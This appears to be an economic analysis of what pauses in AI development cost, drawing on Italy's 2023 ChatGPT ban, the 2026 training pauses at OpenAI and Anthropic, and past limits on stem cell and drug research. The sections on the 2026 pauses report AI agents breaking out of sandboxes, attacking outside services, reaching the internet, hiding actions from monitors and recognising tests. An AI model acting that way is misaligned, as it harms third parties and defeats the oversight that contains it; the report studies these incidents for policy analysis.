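Many Italians probably got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a synthetic control built from other EU countries and found a jump in Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, also rose. Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by studying only the first week, when they assumed few people had a VPN, but the searches jumped within days. *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI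 models* (Kikuchi, 2024) uses internet censorship data from the same fortnight, which cover web traffic rather than what people produced.

Circumvention dilutes the estimate, as does including people who never used ChatGPT:

measured effect = effect on those who lost access × share who lost access

If 40 per cent of Italian programmers used ChatGPT and a quarter of those users evaded the ban, then 30 per cent of programmers lost access, and an average fall of 6.4 per cent across all programmers implies a fall of about 21 per cent among those who lost it. The real shares are unknown, so Kreitmeir and Raschky treat their later results as a lower bound on the effect of losing access. That reading assumes that evading the ban took little time, yet in their first paper they attributed the fall in releases to the time programmers spent getting round it. Such a loss of time would come from the disruption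 and would fade as people adjusted.

The 16-week study is the better guide to a month without ChatGPT, because it covers the whole month and adjusts for differences between the programmers. It points to a modest loss of activity, mostly among newcomers. The 50 per cent figure isn't a sound estimate of the ban's effect, since its own authors have replaced it.

### What happened to share prices

Bertomeu and colleagues looked at what investors thought the ban would cost. They matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 others in the EU and Britain of similar size, profitability and industry. They classed firms in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as exposed, because ChatGPT could do or assist their work the most. Shares in exposed Italian firms underperformed by 8.7 per cent during the ban.

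That number combines two gaps. During the same month, exposed firms in the rest of Europe did 4.7 points better than less exposed firms there. The published estimates imply that exposed firms in Italy did about 4 points worse than less exposed Italian firms:

−4.0 − 4.7 = −8.7

More than half of the estimate therefore depends on the assumption that Italian firms would have shared in the European rise. In a simpler calculation that uses only Italian shares, exposed industries fell behind the others by 1.5 per cent in three days and 5.48 per cent over the whole ban. Newer and smaller firms also fell behind older and larger ones by about 7 per cent.

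The loss is too large to be explained by one month without a chatbot. If a firm worth 15 years of its profits lost an entire month's profit, its value should fall by 1/180, or less than 0.6 per cent. Investors must have been reacting to something longer-lasting, or to unrelated news. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and suggest that the ban had damaged confidence in how Italy would regulate AI. If so, share prices fell more because investors feared future rules than because of the interruption itself. A moratorium could produce the same fear, particularly if nobody knew when it would end.

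The 8.7 per cent figure also can't be applied to the whole Italian economy, because the stock market as a whole showed no significant reaction, possibly because the ban protected large established companies from smaller rivals. If so, other firms gained some of what the exposed firms lost.

Financial analysts offer a cleaner comparison, because Italian and foreign analysts often cover the same company. Any news about that company affects both groups, but only the Italians lost ChatGPT. In the 2023 paper, analysts in Italy became 10.9 per cent less likely to issue a forecast during the ban. The published article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), focuses on these analysts. It used software that detects AI-written text and found that Italian analysts' use of AI fell when the ban began. Forecasts became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices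 for shares widened, a sign that the market was working less efficiently.

*A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) reports Bertomeu's view that policy should rest on careful cost-benefit analysis and public consultation, and that Italy had skipped both. His own research covers only the costs. A full analysis would also have to value the age checks and new rights over personal data that the regulator obtained within four weeks.

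### From a chatbot to a moratorium

Italy took away an existing product, whereas most proposed moratoriums would only delay its successors. Research comparing successive tools comes closer to measuring the loss from such a delay. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined GitHub records for more than 100,000 programmers with data on their use of AI. Compared with working without AI, autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40 per cent, interactive coding agents brought the total gain to 140 per cent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 per cent. A programmer limited to autocomplete would therefore make 42 per cent fewer commits than with interactive agents, and one limited to interactive agents would make 14 per cent fewer than with autonomous agents. These figures overstate the loss to the public, because Demirer and colleagues found that the gains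 shrink sharply between commits and finished software. The Italian researchers' figures probably overstate it too, since they mostly measured similar early-stage activity.

The same numbers show how dated the 2023 findings are. If programmers who now use autonomous agents lost all their AI tools and returned to their old pace, their commits would fall by 64 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent across all Italian programmers in 2023. The two figures cover different groups, but the tools have plainly changed. Faulty answers from the April 2023 version of ChatGPT are weak evidence of what a beginner would lose now.

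Italians also expected ChatGPT to return soon, although nobody had announced a date, so they could postpone some work instead of changing their habits. Over a pause of several years, people might adapt better to the tools they had, or businesses might abandon plans that depended on more capable tools. A month is too short to tell which effect would be larger.

Italians needed only a VPN to evade the ban because ChatGPT was still running in other countries. If developers everywhere had stopped training a new model, there would be no finished version to reach. Evading that moratorium would require a laboratory in a country outside the agreement, which would be much more expensive than a VPN and would alarm other governments far more.

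### Later interruptions

Later interruptions have been less useful to economists. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the world's web traffic, disrupted ChatGPT. The failure was sudden and unrelated to users' productivity, but it also disrupted other online services around the world, so the effect of losing the chatbot would be hard to isolate. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a study that followed office workers through four days without chatbots and then interviewed them. Diaries and interviews can show where people had come to depend on the tools, but they don't provide a comparison with the output of similar people who kept using them.

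A much larger interruption came in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), it was the same model as the restricted Mythos 5, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that legal commentators called the order the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

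Nobody appears to have published a study of how the suspension of Fable 5 affected users' output. Such a study would be difficult because no country kept the model and could serve as a comparison, as Italy's neighbours could for the ChatGPT ban. The public had also used Fable 5 for only three days, which is hardly enough to establish how productive people were with it, whereas Italians had had ChatGPT for four months. Anthropic's statement of 12 June (quoted in Willison, 2026) said that its other models would remain available, so a study could measure, at most, the advantage of Fable 5 over the next best model. In that respect the suspension resembles a pause in development more closely than the Italian ban does, because users kept the older tools and lost the improvement.

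Users of rival models wouldn't be a clean comparison either, because OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers in late June at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Researchers also couldn't simply compare the suspension with the weeks after it, because the model came back with a new filter. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reported that the filter blocked more cybersecurity work and sometimes sent ordinary coding and debugging requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. If a programmer's output didn't recover in July, the cause might have been the interruption or the new filter.

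## What can be learned from the training pauses of 2026?

Italy's ban and the suspension of Fable 5 took finished models away from users. The pauses in the second half of 2026 were closer to a moratorium because OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own training, though other developers carried on. If the pauses measurably slowed either company, the effect should appear in a comparison with its rivals or with its own earlier progress.

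### What the companies stopped

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also attacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then reviewed each job before letting it resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to favour whatever scored well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced these measures on 18 August but did not give exact dates for the two weeks.

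OpenAI was also worried about Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI may have been the first leading laboratory to commit to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, although smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

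In the same summer, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. It disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, and disclosed the pause on 31 August.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, a research model exploited a mistake in how its environment was set up and got partial internet access, so the company stopped training its strongest models. During that pause, it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were concerned about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, but the public learned this only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. A month later, Amodei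 announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model.

| Company | What it halted | How long | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same attack, and evidence about Astra |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in the summer | Claude's break-ins at three organisations |
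| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model's escape to the internet |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to at least January | No incident, according to Amodei |

### Rivals as a comparison group

Comparing OpenAI with Google, Meta or Anthropic in a difference-in-differences analysis would probably give a biased estimate of the effect of OpenAI's summer pause. OpenAI gave rapid progress in its own research as one of its reasons for slowing down. A company that pauses because its models are improving quickly would probably have gained more than its rivals without the pause, which violates the parallel trends assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI would have gained 4.5 points on some capability index over three months and a rival 3.5, and that the pause reduced OpenAI's gain by 0.6 points.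 OpenAI would still gain 3.9 points, 0.4 more than the rival, so the comparison would wrongly suggest that the pause increased OpenAI's gain.

The attack on Hugging Face would have slowed OpenAI even without a pause, because its engineers would still have had to find and repair the weaknesses. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't separate the delay from halted training from the delay from repairs. Comparing OpenAI's progress with its rivals' would also combine the two. A moratorium that began on a date set by law would cause only the delay from halted training, so even an accurate estimate of OpenAI's losses would probably overstate those from a moratorium of the same length and scope.

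Comparing OpenAI with its rivals could understate how much progress it lost by pausing, because the rivals had security problems too. KTVU lists an intrusion by Meta's Muse model, which the company disclosed on 5 August, and three by Google's Gemini, which took place in May and became public in September. Either company may have tightened its security without announcing a pause. Anthropic did announce a pause, which overlapped with OpenAI's. If the two companies lost equal amounts of progress, comparing them would show no loss.

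Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of its progress depended on the work it halted. If half did, a two-week pause delayed progress by about a week. The share might be lower, because researchers can turn to other projects and use the idle chips for them. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, largely because of this kind of substitution. A moratorium on all frontier research would leave much less room for it, so extrapolating from the delay per week of a partial pause would underestimate the delay from a full one.

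The pauses also changed what employees worked on. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment jobs into the newly secured systems first, so this research restarted before the rest. According to UA.News, dozens of Anthropic engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them. If they stay there after January, their absence will continue to slow capability research, and a comparison made next summer would wrongly attribute that slowdown to the six-week postponement.

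OpenAI's new monitoring raises the same problem. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it covers (the computation models perform as they run). With a fixed supply of chips, work that used to need 100 units of computing power now needs 120, so OpenAI can do about 17 per cent less of it. If progress fell in proportion, which is probably too pessimistic, 12 weeks of monitoring would delay progress as much as a two-week halt, and the delay would keep growing. This delay counts against the pause only if OpenAI would not have introduced the monitoring otherwise, and after the attack on Hugging Face it probably would have.

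### A pause that followed no incident

Anthropic's winter postponement seems easier to study because no emergency caused it. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that the company acted "proactively" and that no incident, or credible worry about one, prompted the decision. But Anthropic chose the date and may have picked a convenient one. A commenter on the post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on the later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause may have barely slowed the company.

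Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic delayed pretraining its new model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by a programmer, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, filed on 26 October, in which the company told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so the delay is probably real. The prospectus doesn't show how much the delay slowed progress.

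The length of the pause isn't fixed, because Amodei has said he will extend it if he is unsatisfied with the company's security in January. A longer pause would then be a sign that the security work had gone badly, and bad security might slow the company for other reasons. Researchers who compared long pauses with short ones would confuse the effect of waiting with the effect of a harder security problem.

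Anthropic's share price does not show how much investors thought the postponement would cost. The shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning it made headlines, but investors had been able to read about it in the prospectus for a month, and funds that follow a major share index had to buy the stock that same day. The result of the Italian study of share prices was hard to interpret even though that study had a surprise ban and hundreds of firms to work with.

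Anthropic has roughly estimated how much of its lead it lost through an earlier and longer hold. In October, according to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. This is plausible, since rivals had four months to catch up while customers couldn't buy the model. But the estimate is the company's own, and it concerns a delayed release. Anthropic could still use Mythos internally during those months, whereas a halt to training would leave it with no new model to use.

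### What the companies gained

The clearest gains were in security. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found and used unknown flaws in widely used software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. This let them break out of sandboxes (sealed-off areas for running untrusted programs), move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training. In a statement included in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it also reported that the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

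The pause deserves credit only for repairs that OpenAI would otherwise have made later or not at all. Such flaws can also be found without halting training. In a separate pilot review, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found several others in OpenAI's systems. One of these flaws could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told both groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this when they published their findings.

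Comparing OpenAI's security with that of its rivals would probably understate the gain, because the rivals benefit too. OpenAI's agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on, and the tool's developers have since released corrected versions. Anthropic and Google benefit from that repair as much as OpenAI does.

The summer pause didn't make OpenAI's training secure. The company spent weeks strengthening its isolation and monitoring, restarted its largest run on 28 August, and had another escape on 20 September. The pause may have been too short or addressed the wrong weaknesses, but the second escape doesn't show that it achieved nothing. Without the pause, there might have been more escapes, or OpenAI might have taken longer to contain the September one.

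OpenAI's best result comes from tests that imitated the conditions of the July attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. The two models differ in many ways, and OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour partly to long-running research that began before the pause, so the pause can't account for all of the improvement. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Rodriguez (2026), presenting an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, notes that safety testers found Astra could tell it was in a test about half the time.

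### Comparing a developer with its own past

The other option is to forecast a company's progress from its own record, as Botosaru and colleagues do for policies that cover everyone. A common yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score. Epoch puts the recent rise in the best score at about 15 points a year. If a two-week pause stopped all progress at that pace, it would cost

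15 × 2/52 ≈ 0.6 points

This effect is too small to detect. Epoch's score for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, differs by 0.4 points between two of its published tables. The best score also rises in jumps when companies release new models, so moving one release by a few weeks can change the measured pace more than the pause did. Even a six-week halt would set the best score back by only 1.7 points.

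The forecast also assumes that the earlier pace would have continued, but at Anthropic it had already changed. METR's staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That means the company made between 1.5 and 2.8 years of progress at the old pace in one year. A complete two-week halt would have removed about 0.07 of a year of progress on the same measure. The confidence interval is roughly 18 times as wide as this effect, which is what a researcher would be looking for.

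A much longer pause could go unnoticed if progress were compared with a forecast based on the old pace. At 1.9 times its former speed, Anthropic could stop all work for more than five months of the year and still match its old annual progress. Someone who hadn't noticed the acceleration would conclude that the stoppage hadn't slowed progress.

Other choices in the analysis matter almost as much. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and is 1.4 when the calculation includes every developer's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to these tests less than others do. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

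Public scores also leave out the newest models. The estimate of 1.9 includes some that Anthropic had not released, and an earlier estimate without them was about 1.7. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared. A pause in training affects unreleased models first, so public scores may show its effect months late or not at all.

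Astra's release is a good example of this delay. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run, and Epoch gave it the highest score on the index so far. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run to date, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and most of that work must have taken place earlier, so the improvement from August to September is not evidence that pausing speeds up AI. The runs that OpenAI held back longest in August were for future versions of Astra. The release date of GPT-6.1 can't be used to measure the delay from that hold, because it also reflects the later decision to halt the rollout.

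### The slowdown of 2023

The same method can also suggest that laboratories paused when they did not. No laboratory stopped training after the open letter of March 2023, yet the best score on Epoch's index barely moved between GPT-4's release that month and February 2024. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before it, which puts the earlier pace at roughly 8 points a year. Someone who expected that pace to continue would have predicted about 7 points of progress over those eleven months. Seeing almost none, they might have concluded that the laboratories had paused as the letter asked and that the pause had reduced progress by 7 points, although a real six-month pause would have reduced it by only 4.

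The flat stretch probably reflects how far ahead GPT-4 was when it appeared. Other companies could make a lot of progress catching up with it without raising the record. By December 2024, when OpenAI released the full version of o1, the best score had risen by more than 16 points in 21 months, or about 9 a year, so there was no slowdown over that longer period.

The index contains little data for checking such a forecast with false start dates. Only seven separate six-month periods fit between GPT-4's release and September 2026, and the index was almost flat in at least one of them, from March to September 2023, which would count as a false alarm. One false alarm in seven is about 14 per cent, nearly three times the 5 per cent that researchers usually accept, and seven periods are too few to estimate the true rate. Tracking each company separately would provide more periods, but they wouldn't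 be independent because the companies react to one another.

### Would a longer pause be visible?

A pause of six months would leave a larger gap. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated how long this horizon takes to double. The answer is 89 days using models released since 2024, 131 days using those since 2023, and 196 days using its full record from 2019. If a pause lasts about 182 days and stops all progress, the horizon without it would have been longer by a factor of

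2^(182 ÷ doubling time in days)

| Doubling time | Horizon without a two-week pause | Horizon without a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 12% longer | 4.1 times as long |
| 131 days | 8% longer | 2.6 times as long |
| 196 days | 5% longer | 1.9 times as long |

Under all three estimates, a complete six-month halt would prevent at least a near-doubling in the length of tasks models can handle. This would be much easier to detect than a difference of 5 to 12 per cent, but its size would remain in dispute. If models could handle 16-hour tasks when the pause began, they might have reached tasks of about 30, 42 or 66 hours by the end without it, depending on which past years the forecast uses. The shortest doubling time fits recent models best but is based on the fewest models. The longest is based on more data, but much of it comes from models too old to be very informative about 2026.

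The available tests may not cover such long tasks. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. If models can already complete nearly every task in a test, their scores will level off whether or not anyone pauses. An evaluator who used such a test during a moratorium could mistake the test's limit for an effect of the pause.

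## What did restrictions on other sciences show?

The AI pauses of 2026 lasted weeks and involved two companies. Governments and scientists have restricted other fields for much longer, and the evidence about costs is better where comparable researchers carried on. Of three cases, the evidence is strongest for the American limits on federal money for human embryonic stem cell research in 2001, because foreign laboratories and neighbouring fields remained free to work. It is weaker for the stricter American drug law of 1962, because although Britain kept looser rules for several years, its drug companies also sold to Americans. The evidence is weakest for the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which left almost nobody outside it.

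### Stem cell research after 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the more than 200 cell types in the body, so scientists hoped to use them to study disease and repair damaged tissue. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Obtaining them destroyed embryos, which made the research controversial from the start. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, invited applications for grants, but the Bush administration put these on hold when it took office. In August 2001 the administration announced that federal money could pay for work on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) but not for creating or studying new ones. The policy did not restrict funding from private donors, companies or state governments.

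Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost. They started from 16 articles on human embryonic stem cells, which a June 2001 NIH report had identified as seminal. They counted the papers that cited those articles each year until 2007, reasoning that scientists who build on a discovery nearly always cite it. They sorted the citing papers by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States or abroad.

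A fall in the American share would not by itself have shown that the policy was responsible, because other countries were catching up in science generally. Furman and colleagues therefore compared stem cell research with RNA interference, a way of switching off individual genes, to estimate how the American share would have changed without the policy. Americans had pioneered RNA interference in the same year as the stem cell work, scientists thought it was about as important, and no new policy restricted it. Its methods were also so different that stem cell researchers couldn't easily switch to it.

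The calculation is a difference-in-differences with an extra layer, and it uses ratios instead of subtraction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American papers on stem cells grow by a factor of 1.2 while foreign ones grow by a factor of 3, a ratio of 0.4. In RNA interference, American papers grow by a factor of 2 and foreign ones by 2.5, a ratio of 0.8. American stem cell research has then reached

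0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5

or half of its expected level.

Using the real data, Furman and colleagues estimated that American output was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level in the aftermath of the policy. The shortfall was 51 per cent in 2001 and 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, then narrowed to an average of 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically significant, but this does not show that output had fully recovered. The best estimate for that year was still a shortfall of 21 per cent, and given the standard error, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 per cent below the expected level to 20 per cent above it.

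The recovery was uneven. Output fell by an average of about 33 per cent at the top 25 American universities and 46 per cent at other American institutions, and the top universities recovered almost completely after 2003. They could raise private money: Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. Harvard had to keep its embryonic stem cell work physically separate from anything funded by federal grants, which helps explain why the recovery took years. Researchers could also avoid the restrictions by working with foreign partners. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001, while the number written by Americans alone fell much further.

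### How firm is the stem cell estimate?

The timing of the fall makes it harder to attribute to the policy. American output had already halved in 2001, but the policy came out in August of that year, and Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. They attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the presidential election, which was settled in December 2000, but that could hardly have affected papers published before summer 2001. There was also a gap of 36 per cent in 1999, two years before the policy, but it was significant only at the looser 10 per cent level and had shrunk to 11 per cent by 2000.

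Furman and colleagues accept that the uncertainty, or something they could not observe, may have caused part of the loss. Their study can't separate the effect of the uncertainty from the effect of the policy itself. If scientists did hold back because they feared a restriction, a long public argument over an AI moratorium could slow some research even if no moratorium followed.

The result also depends on the comparison field. Furman and colleagues repeated the analysis with two alternatives: articles published next to the core articles in the same journals, and research on adult or animal stem cells.

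| Comparison | 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | −51% | −59% | −29% |
| Neighbouring articles in the same journals | −37% | −46% | −23% |
| Other stem cell research | −28% (not significant) | −36% | +5% (not significant) |

All three comparisons show a loss in 2002 and 2003, so that part is fairly solid. The size of the loss is less certain, and whether it lasted beyond 2003 depends on which comparison is right.

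Furman and colleagues distrust the comparison with other stem cell research because scientists who lost funding for human embryonic cells could switch to adult or animal cells. But switching would have raised American output in the comparison field and made the shortfall look larger, and the shortfall is smaller here than in the comparison with RNA interference. The policy may have held back American stem cell research of every kind, since many laboratories used several types of cell. If so, this comparison understates the loss. Alternatively, American stem cell research may have been losing ground for unrelated reasons, in which case the comparison with RNA interference overstates the loss.

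Foreign laboratories may not have been a neutral comparison either. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their commitment to the field, partly in the hope of gaining an advantage. If they did so because the Americans had slowed down, the study overstates the American loss. After removing the American gap, the study estimates that stem cell research between 2002 and 2007 was 8 per cent above the level expected from RNA interference research. That suggests little spillover, but the margin of error runs from 44 per cent below the expected level to about double it.

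No federal grant had paid for research on human embryonic stem cells before August 2001, so the policy increased federal funding. It was a restriction only relative to what scientists had expected from the NIH's invitation of 2000, and the estimated loss makes sense only against those expectations.

### California's $3 billion

In 2004 California responded to the federal restrictions by committing $3 billion over ten years to stem cell research. Tham and Staudt, in *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding*, used the synthetic control method to estimate the effect of this money. They found that California produced 20 per cent more stem cell publications than its synthetic counterpart. The average quality of the publications, judged from their citations and text, changed little. The state did more frontier research simply because it published more.

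This evidence is about adding money rather than taking it away, but it suggests that a shortage of money had been holding research back. The national gain may have been smaller than 20 per cent. If California recruited stem cell scientists from other states, the comparison counted their papers twice, once as a gain for California and once as a loss for the states they left. Georgia Tech's *State funding boosts stem cell research in California, other states* (2015) describes a study of four state programmes, which found that California and Connecticut increased their share of the field's publications. A state can also increase its share by recruiting scientists from other states, without adding to the total.

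USC Schaeffer Center's *The Economic Case for Public Investment in Stem Cell Research* credits the programme with more than 56,000 jobs and about $10 billion of economic activity. Those figures measure the economic effects of the state's spending, not how much faster anyone found a treatment. Spending $3 billion on roads or schools would also have created jobs.

The recovery was expensive, and publication counts don't measure that expense. Universities built duplicate laboratories, donors gave money they might have given to other research, and California's taxpayers took on a large commitment. Even if American output returned to its expected level by 2007, the restriction meant that the country was paying more for the same number of papers.

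### The drug lag

Before 1962, an American company had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and could sell it unless the agency objected within a set time. In 1962, Congress required proof that the drug worked, gave the FDA control over tests on people and removed the deadline. The average time to approval rose from seven months before the law to 27 months by 1967, according to rough figures in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978). Americans began to get new medicines later than the British did, and did not get some at all. Economists and doctors called this the drug lag.

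Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated the loss by using data from 1948 to 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would otherwise have introduced after 1962. He based the prediction on how the number of new drugs each year had varied with the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. He predicted about 41 new drugs a year, but companies introduced only 16. The gap of 25 a year adds up to 200 missing drugs by 1970, and Peltzman attributed all of it to the law.

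That last step is the weak one, because the forecast couldn't separate the law's effect from the effects of anything else that changed after 1962. Peltzman had only 15 years of data to estimate the relationship from, so he couldn't test whether it had held over earlier long periods.

Peltzman checked his result against Britain, using figures from William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many between 1966 and 1971. If Britain shows what would have happened without the law, the law reduced American introductions by 54 per cent. Peltzman's forecast implies a reduction of 66 per cent over the later period. The two methods have different weaknesses but gave fairly similar answers. Peltzman thought the British comparison understated the fall, because most drugs sold in Britain came from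 companies with large American sales. A drug no longer worth developing for the American market might never reach Britain either.

Wardell compared the medicines available in the two countries class by class. According to Grabowski and colleagues' summary, the American lag was much larger for heart drugs than for antibiotics. They note that it's presumably easier to prove that an antibiotic works. This pattern is some evidence that the rules caused the lag, since there's no obvious reason a general shortage of new ideas would affect the two countries differently in just the classes where proof is harder.

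### Britain as a second-best experiment

Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain more carefully, in what they called a "second-best" experiment. For each country, they divided the number of new drugs discovered in its own laboratories by research spending, rather than counting all new drugs on sale. This kept American discoveries that were also sold in Britain out of the British figures.

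| New drugs per million dollars of research | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1961 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1966–1970 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| Fell by a factor of | 5.9 | 2.8 |

Research became much less productive in both countries, so something besides the American law was at work. The part specific to the United States is

5.9 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 2.1

which means that the law roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. Regressions with different assumptions gave factors between 1.8 and 2.3. On these figures the law explains more than a third of the rise in costs, a far smaller share than Peltzman's.

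Regulation also affected British drug companies. Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies designed many of their drugs with American buyers in mind. Both probably reduced British productivity, but Grabowski and colleagues attributed none of the British decline to regulation. That makes the American law look less harmful than it was. They deliberately chose assumptions that would understate the harm so that they could present their result as a minimum.

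The minimum may be too high, because some of the American decline since 1960 and 1961 came before the law. By Peltzman's count, American companies introduced 63 new drugs in 1959 and only 27 in 1962, just before the law passed. If Britain had no similar slump, the comparison wrongly counts that earlier decline as an effect of the law. Grabowski and colleagues had British figures for only two years before 1962, so they could not check whether drug introductions in the two countries had followed similar trends before then.

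### What the critics said about drugs

Grabowski and colleagues collected other explanations for the American decline. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in Europe, would have made doctors warier of new drugs and companies warier of selling them even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing for the next couple of years". An executive at the drug company Eli Lilly said that better science would have led companies to do more safety tests anyway. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, suggested that researchers had already made the easier discoveries.

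All of these would have affected Britain as well, and thalidomide affected Britain more directly than it did the United States. The main advantage of the British comparison over Peltzman's forecast is that it deals with the objections without measuring each one.

The decline in new drugs appears to have been real, and not mostly a loss of drugs that nobody needed. Schmidt had earlier argued that it was an illusion, because the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. But drugs introduced in the previous five years fell from 20 per cent of prescription drug sales in 1961 to 5.5 per cent in 1971, so buyers were missing more than a few marginal products. Expert reviews that Peltzman examined rated fewer than 10 per cent of the drugs introduced before the law ineffective, and the same was true of those introduced after it.

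Peltzman also estimated the value of the loss. If companies had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims before 1962, demand for new drugs should have dropped once people had tried them. He used the size of that drop to estimate how much waste the law prevented, and compared it with what buyers would have gained from the missing drugs. He concluded that the law had a net cost equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile in a libertarian magazine, put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year and described it as preventable sickness and death. But Peltzman's article measured what people were willing to pay, not sickness and death, so it left out any benefit a drug would have had for someone too poor to buy it.

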